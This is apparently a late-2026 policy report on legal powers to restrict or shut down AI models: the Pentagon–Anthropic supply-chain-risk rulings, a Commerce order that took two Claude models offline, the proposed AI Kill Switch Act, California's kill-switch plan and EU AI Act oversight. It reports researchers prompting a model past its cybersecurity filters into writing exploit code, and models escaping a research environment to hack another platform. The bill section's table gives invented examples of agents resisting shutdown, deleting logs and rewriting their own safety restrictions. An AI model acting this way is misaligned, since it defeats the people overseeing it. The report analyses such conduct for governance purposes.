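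The outcome depended heavily on how the court read two verbs, "manipulate" and "deny". Anthropic argued that Congress meant to stop hostile states and other bad actors, so a supplier had to have some ill intent to be a "supply chain risk". The majority disagreed. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that Katsas and Rao took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. Neither definition requires a bad motive, so the test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

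The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It reasoned that the Pentagon, citing urgency, had designated Anthropic immediately, but had notified the company promptly and given it a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for Amodei's views on AI regulation.

The government has a good practical argument. If a soldier's software won't carry out an order, the soldier faces the same problem whether the programmer was a spy or a conscientious engineer. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed a brief supporting the government, argued that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter critical technology can be an operational risk even if the supplier doesn't intend sabotage.

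Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded from the same list of verbs and the law's history that the law targets "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a security risk once it is willing and able to enforce a limit the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

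Henderson's reading of the statute seems better. "Otherwise manipulate" ends a list that starts with sabotage and maliciously introducing unwanted functions, and readers normally take a catch-all phrase to mean more of the same. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words indicate that it had different threats in mind. The majority's strong textual point is the phrase "any person", which is much broader than "adversary" in the older statute. But Congress could have wanted to cover any saboteur, including American ones, without covering companies that merely negotiate hard.

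CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, fears that the ruling gives the government a way to coerce its suppliers. The concern is fair, though CCIA's members would benefit from a narrower law.

### Why the California court sided with Anthropic

Lin considered the older statute and the posts by Trump and Hegseth. On 27 August she found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252, because Congress had aimed it at covert acts and hacks. A company doesn't become an adversary of the United States by asking awkward questions or insisting on contract terms. On the "black box" point, she noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other model of that kind, so if unpredictability were enough, the Pentagon could designate every AI supplier it has.

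The Pentagon had also skipped steps. Hegseth stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but he never said which ones he had considered and discussed none in his identical letters to six groups of legislators. The regulations called for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael, the under secretary for research, wrote the assessment while he was negotiating the contract. One obvious less intrusive measure was to use ordinary procurement rules to stop buying Claude, which Anthropic had offered to help with. The government replied that this would not stop Anthropic from working as a subcontractor, but Michael's memo had not mentioned that problem, and Lin thought ordinary rules already dealt with it.

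On free speech, the government said it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin did not believe this. Hegseth had denounced the company's "arrogance", and Michael wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic became hostile "through the press". In another filing, the government had said that Anthropic might tamper with its models whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that accepting Hegseth's terms would not have protected the company. She was also struck by Michael's friendly email of 4 March. He might have wanted Claude despite the risk, though that would be an odd attitude towards a suspected saboteur.

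### How both rulings can stand

Hegseth made two designations, and Congress requires that they be challenged in different courts. Only the D.C. Circuit can review an action under section 4713, so Lin could not review that designation. The D.C. Circuit was not reviewing the section 3252 designation or Trump's order. Appeals from Lin's court go to the Ninth Circuit rather than the D.C. Circuit. The government appealed her preliminary injunction there in April, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

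The result resembles the one MeriTalk described in April, when the courts had made only preliminary rulings. The Pentagon may exclude Anthropic, and its contractors may not use Claude on Pentagon work. Other agencies may use Claude, and so may those contractors in their other business. For example, an engineering firm that designs radar for the Air Force and bridges for a state government can use Claude only for the bridges.

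The different statutes explain most of the conflict, but the courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Judge Lin thought the government was punishing Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit thought the Pentagon was reacting to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. Both courts were considering overlapping events and largely the same officials. The Supreme Court could settle the question of motive on appeal, but neither case has reached it.

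On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to have either the same three judges or the full court rehear the case (Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the September ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he skipped the notice Congress required. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are not many to base a forecast on, and the September ruling stands until the court acts.

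### What a contract can settle

Much of this dispute was about decisions that the two sides could have written down in advance. The court record shows how some of those decisions worked for Claude on the Pentagon's systems and suggests what a better contract would add.

| Decision | How it worked for Claude | What a contract could add |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the model | Anthropic offers a new model, and the Pentagon tests it and decides whether to install it | How long the old version stays in service, and what the supplier must disclose about changes in what the model refuses |
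| Suspending it | Anthropic had no technical means to do so | Whether the supplier may ask for a suspension, whom it must ask, and whether use continues while they argue |
| Withdrawing it | The government set a six-month phase-out and Trump threatened Anthropic with criminal consequences if it was unhelpful | A fixed notice period, with a duty on the supplier to help during the changeover |
| Allowing an exception to a limit | A telephone call to Anthropic, by Michael's account | Exceptions agreed beforehand, or a named person who must answer within minutes |

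The telephone call is the term that would worry a commander most. Michael said that in a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. He treated this as a demand for a role in military decisions, but Lin saw it as an offer to relax a rule. Either way, an officer with one minute to decide cannot wait for a company in San Francisco to answer the phone, so the contract needs to specify what she may do if nobody does. Letting her proceed would weaken the limit in exactly the cases it was meant for, while requiring her to stop would give the company something close to the veto that Hegseth complained about.

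The Pentagon got Claude through partner platforms and a prime contractor, whose own contract included Anthropic's terms of use. A notice clause between Anthropic and that contractor is of little use to a unit in the field unless the contractor must pass the notice on quickly.

A contract cannot stop an agency head from using section 4713. Under the September ruling, a supplier that negotiates a right to suspend its model, and has the means to do so, may give the Pentagon grounds to exclude it. Trump's June memorandum on military AI, described in the previous section, also bars companies from having the ability to disable a system that troops depend on. A civilian agency has more freedom, and might want its supplier to be able to suspend a fraud model at night, provided the supplier calls the agency's duty engineer first.

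Keeping the supplier away from the controls also has a drawback. Suppose Anthropic discovers on a Saturday that a version of Claude misreads map coordinates, and an intelligence unit is running that version on its own network. The company cannot shut it down or see who is using it. It can only warn the Pentagon or its contractor and hope the message reaches someone who can switch the model off. The contract should name that person, who needs permission to act on the warning before anyone in Washington has read it.

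## The 2026 order that took two AI models offline, and the shutdown bills that followed

Anthropic cannot reach the copies of Claude on the Pentagon's own systems, but it can switch off a model that customers use through Anthropic's servers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and within hours Anthropic disabled both for everyone. The department used export-control law, which Congress designed for goods, software and technical information that leave the country. In July two members of Congress proposed giving the Secretary of Homeland Security an explicit power to order such shutdowns, and in November California's governor proposed a similar power for his state.

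### A letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable and Mythos, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable was for the general public and has filters that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos has fewer safeguards and was released only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then used prompts to get past Fable's filters, and it identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026).

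The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had received only spoken evidence of a narrow trick, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

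Anthropic received the letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick also threatened civil and criminal penalties. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says the company had 90 minutes to comply.

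Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order covered a Canadian on a temporary visa in Seattle but not an American in Paris. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users, including Americans, and left its other models running. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, adds that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect nationality data, according to HSF Kramer. A second order of this kind might therefore leave Americans with access.

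Daily talks followed. Anthropic trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests. On 26 June Lutnick let listed organisations, including their foreign employees, use Mythos again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the restrictions on Fable and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day.

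It is still hard to judge how dangerous the weakness was. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, including competitors' and some of its own weaker ones, and all of them could write the exploit in Amazon's report. If that is right, the ability remained available in other models after the order removed two. But Anthropic ran the tests in its own defence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision came from an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global (2026)).

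### The government's own users

Defense One (2026) reported that parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main U.S. signals intelligence agency, lost access to Mythos 5. The agency may still have had limited ways to use the technology, and one source said it might be able to use earlier versions under older arrangements.

NSA analysts need security clearances, so nearly all of them are American citizens, and the letter did not forbid them to use Mythos. They lost access because Anthropic shut the model off for everyone. An intelligence agency's account should be among the easiest to identify and keep open, so the short deadline may have mattered as much as the missing nationality records.

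The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which had no formal opportunity to warn Commerce about this. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary applications for export licences, but Kessler testified that a letter like Lutnick's does not need their approval. Government agencies regained Mythos through the 26 June decision, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). For those NSA offices, a trade rule from a department with no authority over them had the same effect as an emergency override.

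### A private letter in place of a public rule

Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Under the Export Administration Regulations, the bureau can privately inform one company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation normally needed for a new regulation. Commerce has used these letters fairly often to stop sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China.

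Those letters usually name particular customers or uses. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the Anthropic letter's breadth unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national.

The letter's breadth also fits badly with the rule Lutnick cited. Section 744.22 of the regulations concerns military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Officials feared that such users could obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But the letter applied equally to a schoolteacher in Denmark, and it did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Lutnick also cited a clause of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential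 to national security. That clause suits a new AI model better, but it allows only export controls.

### Is using a model from a distance an export?

Lutnick's letter was lawful only if Anthropic exports something when Fable answers users such as a Canadian nurse on a temporary visa in Boston and her brother in Toronto. The model stays on a server in the United States in both cases. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, identifies three possible exports: the model's weights, its answers, or access to the running model.

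Export law applies most clearly to a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. Sending them to Toronto would be an export. Giving them to a foreign employee in San Francisco would be a "deemed export", because the regulations treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But neither the nurse nor her brother ever receives the weights. A control on the weights would affect only Anthropic's foreign staff, and Rozenshtein points out that the company might need some of them to repair the fault that worried the government.

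The answers do reach users, and some might count as controlled "technology", which the regulations define to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item. If Fable explained to the brother how to build a controlled hacking tool, Anthropic would arguably have exported that explanation, but a soup recipe would not count. Lutnick's letter named the two models rather than any type of answer. To ban every answer because a few might be dangerous, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous ones, which the two sides disputed.

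The government's best argument about access is practical. A foreign laboratory can send a model enormous numbers of questions and train its own model on the replies, a method called distillation. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese companies do this. If enough access lets a rival reproduce much of the model, using it looks little different from taking it. Commerce could also point out that Congress has accepted its broad definition of "export" for years, and that the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services.

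Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives the main answers to this. A deemed export requires a "release" that reveals the technology, and Commerce explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access is not enough. The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. It also excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation similarly involves laborious reconstruction. The Treasury's sanctions rest on a different statute with different wording.

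Rozenshtein adds that in January 2026 the House passed a Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to foreign use of American technology over the internet, apparently because members thought existing law did not cover such use. The bill is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, because legislators sometimes pass a bill merely to remove doubt and because it reflects only one chamber's view in 2026.

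The nurse's case is harder for the government than her brother's, because an answer to him crosses a border, while nothing in her case leaves the country. Commerce had the power to cut her off only if her conversation with Fable was a "release". Rozenshtein called the government's legal framework "facially plausible", but he was writing the day before Bloomberg published the letter. On the text of the regulations, the case against treating access as an export seems stronger, though a judge facing an actual cyberattack might still find a way to treat it as one.

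The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers more kinds of dealings than export law does, but it would have been an awkward substitute because it exempts informational materials.

### Who could review the order

Anthropic could apply for a licence, negotiate or sue. It negotiated and had its models back online in less than three weeks, less time than most lawsuits take.

One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, did sue. The legal technology company, which has staff in Canada, filed in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June. It argued that the order exceeded every statute the government might rely on, and that Congress would have to authorise such a power clearly under the major questions doctrine, which three justices had applied to the tariffs in February. Legion also told the court that losing the models was making it less viable as a business.

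Legion faced a harder case than it would have against most agencies, because Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A plaintiff therefore has to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, not just that it was unreasonable or ignored the evidence. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, so the court may have had nothing left to stop.

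Members of Congress asked questions in two letters, neither of which could compel anything. On 18 June members of the House wrote to Commerce about what they called a significant new use of export powers (U.S. House of Representatives' *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). In August several senators asked for an unclassified explanation within 30 days and said that evaluating advanced models ultimately "requires a statutory framework" (U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026)).

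The order may have more influence as a threat than as a precedent. Ten days before it was issued, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme in which developers show the government new models before release. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company volunteer, Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal". On 26 June, the day Lutnick relaxed the controls on Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, after what HSF Kramer describes as a request from the administration. A company that expects a letter like Lutnick's may restrict its own model first, leaving no order for a court to review.

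### What the Defense Production Act could add

The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic in February, is mainly a law for getting things made and delivered. It lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other orders. The president could have used it to keep the NSA supplied with Mythos while everyone else was cut off. It is less clear whether the Act would let him make a company build a version of a model it doesn't sell.

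The act is poorly suited to a shutdown. It also lets the president allocate services and facilities to promote national defence, and a bold government lawyer might argue that he could use this power to deny the public a model by reserving all its capacity for the military. A court would probably ask why a law about supply should let him stop supply altogether. The act doesn't let the government take over a system and run it, either. The original act allowed the government to requisition property, and it was one of the statutes Truman chose not to use for the steel mills, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953.

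### The AI Kill Switch Act: who would have to obey

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed research environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Two days later Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a House bill that would settle many of the questions Lutnick's letter left open. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would add a section to the Homeland Security Act under which the Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the director of CISA, the agency that orders civilian departments to disconnect insecure software.

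The bill applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices and the company offers the system to others, for instance as an online service. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Secretary would update these definitions every year, so the thresholds could change without a new statute.

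Companies above the thresholds would have to keep the technical ability to do four things:

- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the model down

When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would also have to consider requiring less drastic measures. A company might slow the model down, disable one capability, or move an operation that depends on the model to a backup or an earlier version. These measures are for cases with credible evidence that an incident may happen. The Secretary would also need to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

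### When the Secretary could give an order

A separate clause with a narrower trigger grants the power to give orders. Before giving an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, though neither has to agree, and must determine that a covered incident "has occurred". There are four kinds of covered incident, and none counts if it happens during structured testing.

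| Covered incident | An invented example |
|---|---|
| The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down | An AI agent copies itself to another server while engineers are trying to stop it |
| The model does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | A model that schedules repairs for a water company shuts off the supply to several hospitals |
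| The model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | An agent deletes its own commands from a security log |
| Loss of control: the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | A coding agent rewrites its safety restrictions without permission |

The Secretary could not use this power to prevent a first incident, even with good evidence that one was coming. The rules might require the company to have a way to stop the system, but the company would decide whether to use it. But three of the four kinds of incident need not have hurt anyone, so the Secretary could sometimes act before any harm occurs. If an agent tampers with its log, for example, the Secretary can order a shutdown before it does any damage.

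Lutnick's order would probably not have met this standard. Amazon's researchers had tricked Fable into doing something its filters should have blocked, apparently in a test. Nobody died, and the model had not resisted a shutdown. The OpenAI incident that publicized the bill fits the standard better, though the company's lawyers could argue that it began in a research environment. The government would reply that a test is no longer structured once the models have left it and broken into another company.

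A company also has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. The Secretary must determine that an incident has occurred before using the emergency power, so the power could go unused for two weeks if the Secretary first learns of the incident from the company's report.

### What happens after the order

The company's response must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, and could be any of the four actions above. The company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The Secretary then verifies compliance, inspecting the site if necessary, and reports to Congress.

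The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force while it waits. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request is denied. The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. The order does not expire, whereas CISA's directives to agencies must last for the shortest period practicable. A company under this bill could still be waiting for a judgment months after the danger had passed.

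A company that violates the order could be fined up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for violating other parts of the section. At the maximum rate, a company that only just met the revenue threshold would owe a year's AI revenue after 25 days. The Secretary can impose a fine only after notice and a hearing, so a company that refuses the order would not have to pay immediately. The Attorney General could ask a court to order it to comply.

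The bill had not become law by early December 2026. If both chambers do not pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) described it as one of the few bipartisan proposals on the subject and said another pair of House members already had a very different, competing plan.

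### How the bill would affect a government agency

The benefits agency with the faulty fraud model appears to fall outside the bill if it runs the model itself, because it does not offer the model to others or earn $500 million from it. This would be true even if the agency had downloaded an expensive model that another organisation had trained, because the bill puts its duties on companies that sell access. The Secretary would be left with CISA's emergency directives, which probably do not cover a malfunction without a security problem.

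An agency that rents its model could lose access to it through no fault of its own. Suppose the agency sends claims to a commercial model, and on Friday evening an AI agent running on the same model goes out of control inside a bank. The Secretary orders the supplier to shut the model down. The agency's claims are going through normally, but at six in the morning there may be no scores and therefore no payments. Under the bill, the supplier must notify the agency only "to the extent practicable", and only the supplier can ask for reconsideration or petition the court.

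A narrower order could avoid this by suspending only the bank's account, and CISA could use its existing links with federal agencies to warn them. But the agency should not count on either happening. The clause about moving operations to a backup is about what the Secretary considers when writing rules for companies. It does not require the agency to have a backup.

The bill has no exemption for national security systems. It would require a supplier to be able to shut down its model, which Trump's June memorandum forbids for systems that troops depend on. A statute would override the memorandum, so if the bill passed unchanged, Anthropic might have to build the control that Michael had wrongly accused it of having over the Pentagon's copies of Claude. The Secretary could perhaps avoid this by redefining which systems the law covers.

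### California's proposal

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September. It required a state agency to recommend changes to California's AI laws by 16 November, including a possible requirement that developers of the most advanced models build a "kill switch" and let an independent organisation keep checking that it works. The order did not give anyone the power to shut down an AI system.

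The recommendations Newsom published on 18 November would require companies to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the state could use this power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Companies would also have to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours, instead of the 15 days California now allows.

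Under California's proposal, as under the federal bill, an order takes effect immediately, and the company must comply before any court has reviewed it. But California would give the company the first chance to act. That is sensible when the company knows its model best and wants to stop it, and it should make state orders rare. However, an official must then establish that the company has refused, which could be difficult at night if the company says it is still investigating.

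None of this is law yet. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with it quickly on "real shutdown authority". Lawmakers will need to decide which official signs the order and how soon a judge hears the company. They will also have to consider federal agencies, because most of the leading AI companies are in California and an order to shut down a model there could take it away from the Treasury or the NSA. A state cannot regulate the federal government's own operations, so a company that supplies federal agencies would have a strong argument for continuing to serve at least those customers.

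### Misuse, lost defences and a switch that others might press

Rasser worries most about who holds the power. Lutnick's order came after the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and a senior official had publicly called Amodei a liar. Rasser writes that an objective observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. A formal shutdown power would let a hostile administration act without having to stretch export law.

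Lieu says the government should have "clear authority and process" for stopping a rogue model. His bill improves on a secret letter because the Secretary must find that a listed incident has happened, report to Congress and defend the order in court. The weak point is the term "loss of control". Developers often find that a model has pursued something they did not intend, so a Secretary who wanted to punish a company could probably find an example. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, as long as the process is fair, transparent and based on technical facts.

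Rasser would put more limits on the power. He proposes an independent agency that could conduct a 72-hour emergency review, issue a temporary order and then publish a written finding within 30 days. The order would lapse if the agency missed its deadline. Under his proposal, a narrow weakness like the one in Fable might have led only to a repair and closer monitoring. Seventy-two hours is too long if a model is already attacking a power grid, so the scheme would suit disputes about what a model could do better than an incident in progress. He would build the agency on the Commerce Department's testing centre, which has about 30 staff.

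A shutdown also takes a tool away from defenders. Trusted organisations were using Mythos to find weaknesses in software before attackers did, and Axios reports that allied countries' cyber capabilities suffered when it went offline. Attackers using other models were unaffected. The sponsors' graduated measures would help, since a company could block one dangerous function and leave the rest of the model available to hospitals and banks. Moran said that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should", and presented the bill as a way for people to keep control of it.

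Foreign governments have a related concern, because they would be relying on models that Washington can turn off. Politico reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked American diplomats to push back against talk of a "kill switch" in US technology. News of the request came out the day before Lieu and Moran introduced a bill with "kill switch" in its title.

The shutdown switch could itself become a target. If one command can stop a model that thousands of organisations use, a hostile state could do great harm by stealing the password or by fooling an engineer with a forged order. The bill directs CISA to publish voluntary standards for shutting models down, but it does not require companies to protect the switch or to confirm that an order came from the Secretary. A company could reduce the danger by requiring two people to approve a full shutdown, though this would slow a genuine one.

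The switch might also fail. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with an imaginary AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. Someone would then have to cut the network or the electricity. California's proposal for regular independent checks does more to address this problem than the federal bill, which requires the Secretary to verify a shutdown only after ordering one.

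## The European Union: overseers, regulators and courts that can halt a public authority's AI

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies to public authorities as well as companies, and it lets people at several levels stop a system. The level closest to the system is a human overseer, whom the public body must appoint. The next levels are the body's managers, then national regulators and, for general-purpose models, the European Commission, the EU's executive. But in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules on overseers until December 2027 at the earliest. For now, anyone outside a government who wants to halt its AI mostly has to rely on human rights and data protection law.

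Suppose the benefits agency were Dutch, and its fraud model failed at nine on a Friday night with payments due at six in the morning. The model would probably count as high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits. The agency would find it harder than an American one to argue that its model only helps investigators choose files, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles individuals.

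### The overseer and her stop button

The Act splits responsibility between the supplier and the organisation using the system. An agency that builds its own model is both.

The supplier must build in a way to stop the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to ignore or reverse its output, and to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. Turning off the fraud scoring alone might hold up everybody's payments, and the supplier is supposed to consider that before delivery.

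The agency must choose an overseer who has "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Neither that article nor Article 14, which provides for a stop button, expressly lets the overseer press it without asking anyone, but it is hard to see what else "authority" could mean. Under one of the AI Act's introductory recitals, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers are expected to decide "if, when and how to intervene". An agency that made its overseer call a director first would be taking that decision away from her.

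An agency still has some room to limit human oversight. The supplier must enable the overseer only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the agency remains free to organise its own staff. But people must be able to oversee the system effectively whenever it is in use, so the agency could not easily justify having nobody on duty on a Friday night.

The AI Act gives the overseer very little protection. Article 26 has no rule against disciplining someone who stops a system in good faith and turns out to be wrong. The Act extends the EU's whistleblower law to people who report breaches of the Act, but stopping a system does not count as reporting a breach. Her protection from discipline depends on national employment law and on what the agency has promised her in writing.

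For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera, the Act requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, so one doubtful officer can prevent an arrest based on that match. But a member state can drop this rule if it considers it disproportionate for police, border and asylum work, where a false match does the most harm.

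### When the agency itself must suspend use

Article 26 also binds the agency as a whole. If the agency has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the regulator without undue delay.

This clause would work better on Friday night than the American duty to discontinue AI that breaches the required practices, because the Dutch agency would need only a reason to suspect harm, whether or not its paperwork was in order. Oddly, the clause refers to risks from use "in accordance with the instructions". A lawyer could argue that an agency that ignored the instructions has no duty to suspend under this clause, though it would be in breach of its separate duty to follow them.

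The Act doesn't specify which official decides to suspend a system's use. The overseer will usually be the first to have "reason to consider" that the system may present a risk. If she has real authority to suspend its use, the agency can comply through her; otherwise, someone must take the decision to a manager.

Police face a stricter rule when they use facial recognition to search recorded footage for a suspect. They need authorisation from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to court review. They must request it beforehand or within 48 hours, except when making a first identification from objective facts linked to the offence. If the judge or authority refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the data. The Act bans live facial recognition in public places except for a few serious purposes, and an urgent request for one of those purposes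 must be made within 24 hours. These are among the few provisions in the Act that let a judge or another authority end a particular use within days.

### What applies now and what the EU postponed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable on 27 July 2026, six days before most high-risk rules were due to apply.

| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
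| Banned practices, including most live facial recognition by police in public places | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties of companies that supply general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Regulators' power to act against risky systems; the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| Stop button, overseer and duty to suspend, for listed uses such as benefits, policing and migration | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
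| The same duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |
| The same duties for older systems intended for public authorities, if nobody has significantly changed their design | 2 August 2030 |

The EU's stated reason was that technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems.

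The last row matters most to a government. If the Dutch agency installs its fraud model in November 2027 and does not change its design, it can run the model without an overseer until August 2030. Friday's update might change the design enough to end that grace period early, but an ordinary correction probably would not.

The postponement also weakens a power that already applies. A regulator must normally find that a system breaches the Act before ordering anything, and until December 2027 there are few rules for the fraud model to breach. According to a recital reproduced in springlex (2024), the procedure is for high-risk systems, prohibited systems and systems that break transparency rules. Today the regulator could act against a banned form of social scoring but would struggle to find legal grounds to stop a badly updated fraud model.

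### Regulators who can order a public body to stop

Each member state must appoint at least one "market surveillance authority", a term from product safety law. These authorities normally take unsafe toys and heaters off the market, and the Act applies the same enforcement system to AI, including AI that ministries use.

The European Commission's *Article 79* sets out the steps. The authority evaluates the system and, if it finds a breach, orders the supplier or the agency to correct the system, withdraw it from the market or recall it, within 15 working days at most. A recall would help the claimants because it includes disabling a system that organisations already have, whereas a withdrawal only keeps the system from new customers. If the supplier or agency does not take adequate action in time, the authority must itself restrict or prohibit the system nationally. It then notifies the Commission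 and the other member states, and if none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified.

*Article 18 Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019) also requires the authority to give the organisation at least ten working days to respond before issuing the order. An agency that used both periods in full would have five weeks, on top of the time the evaluation took.

In urgent cases, the authority can act first and hold the hearing afterwards. Once the high-risk rules apply, it will have to act within seven days of receiving a report of a serious incident, according to myctrl.tools' *Article 73.8*. From then on, it will also be able to order measures against a system that complies with every rule but is still dangerous. No minimum delay would then prevent it from acting on Friday night, but it would have to know about the fault and have an official on duty who could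 sign an order.

Some countries had barely begun to set up these authorities. The deadline for designating them was August 2025, but in April 2026 the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed contact points for only eight of the 27 member states, and three of those were provisional. It listed none for Germany, France or the Netherlands, though some states may have chosen an authority that the list did not yet show.

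A regulator may also hesitate to give orders to a ministry, since both belong to the same state. The Commission wants regulators to be independent and impartial, and anyone can complain to them. But the Act lets each country decide how far its regulators may fine public bodies, so a ministry that ignored an order might face a court case and bad publicity but no fine.

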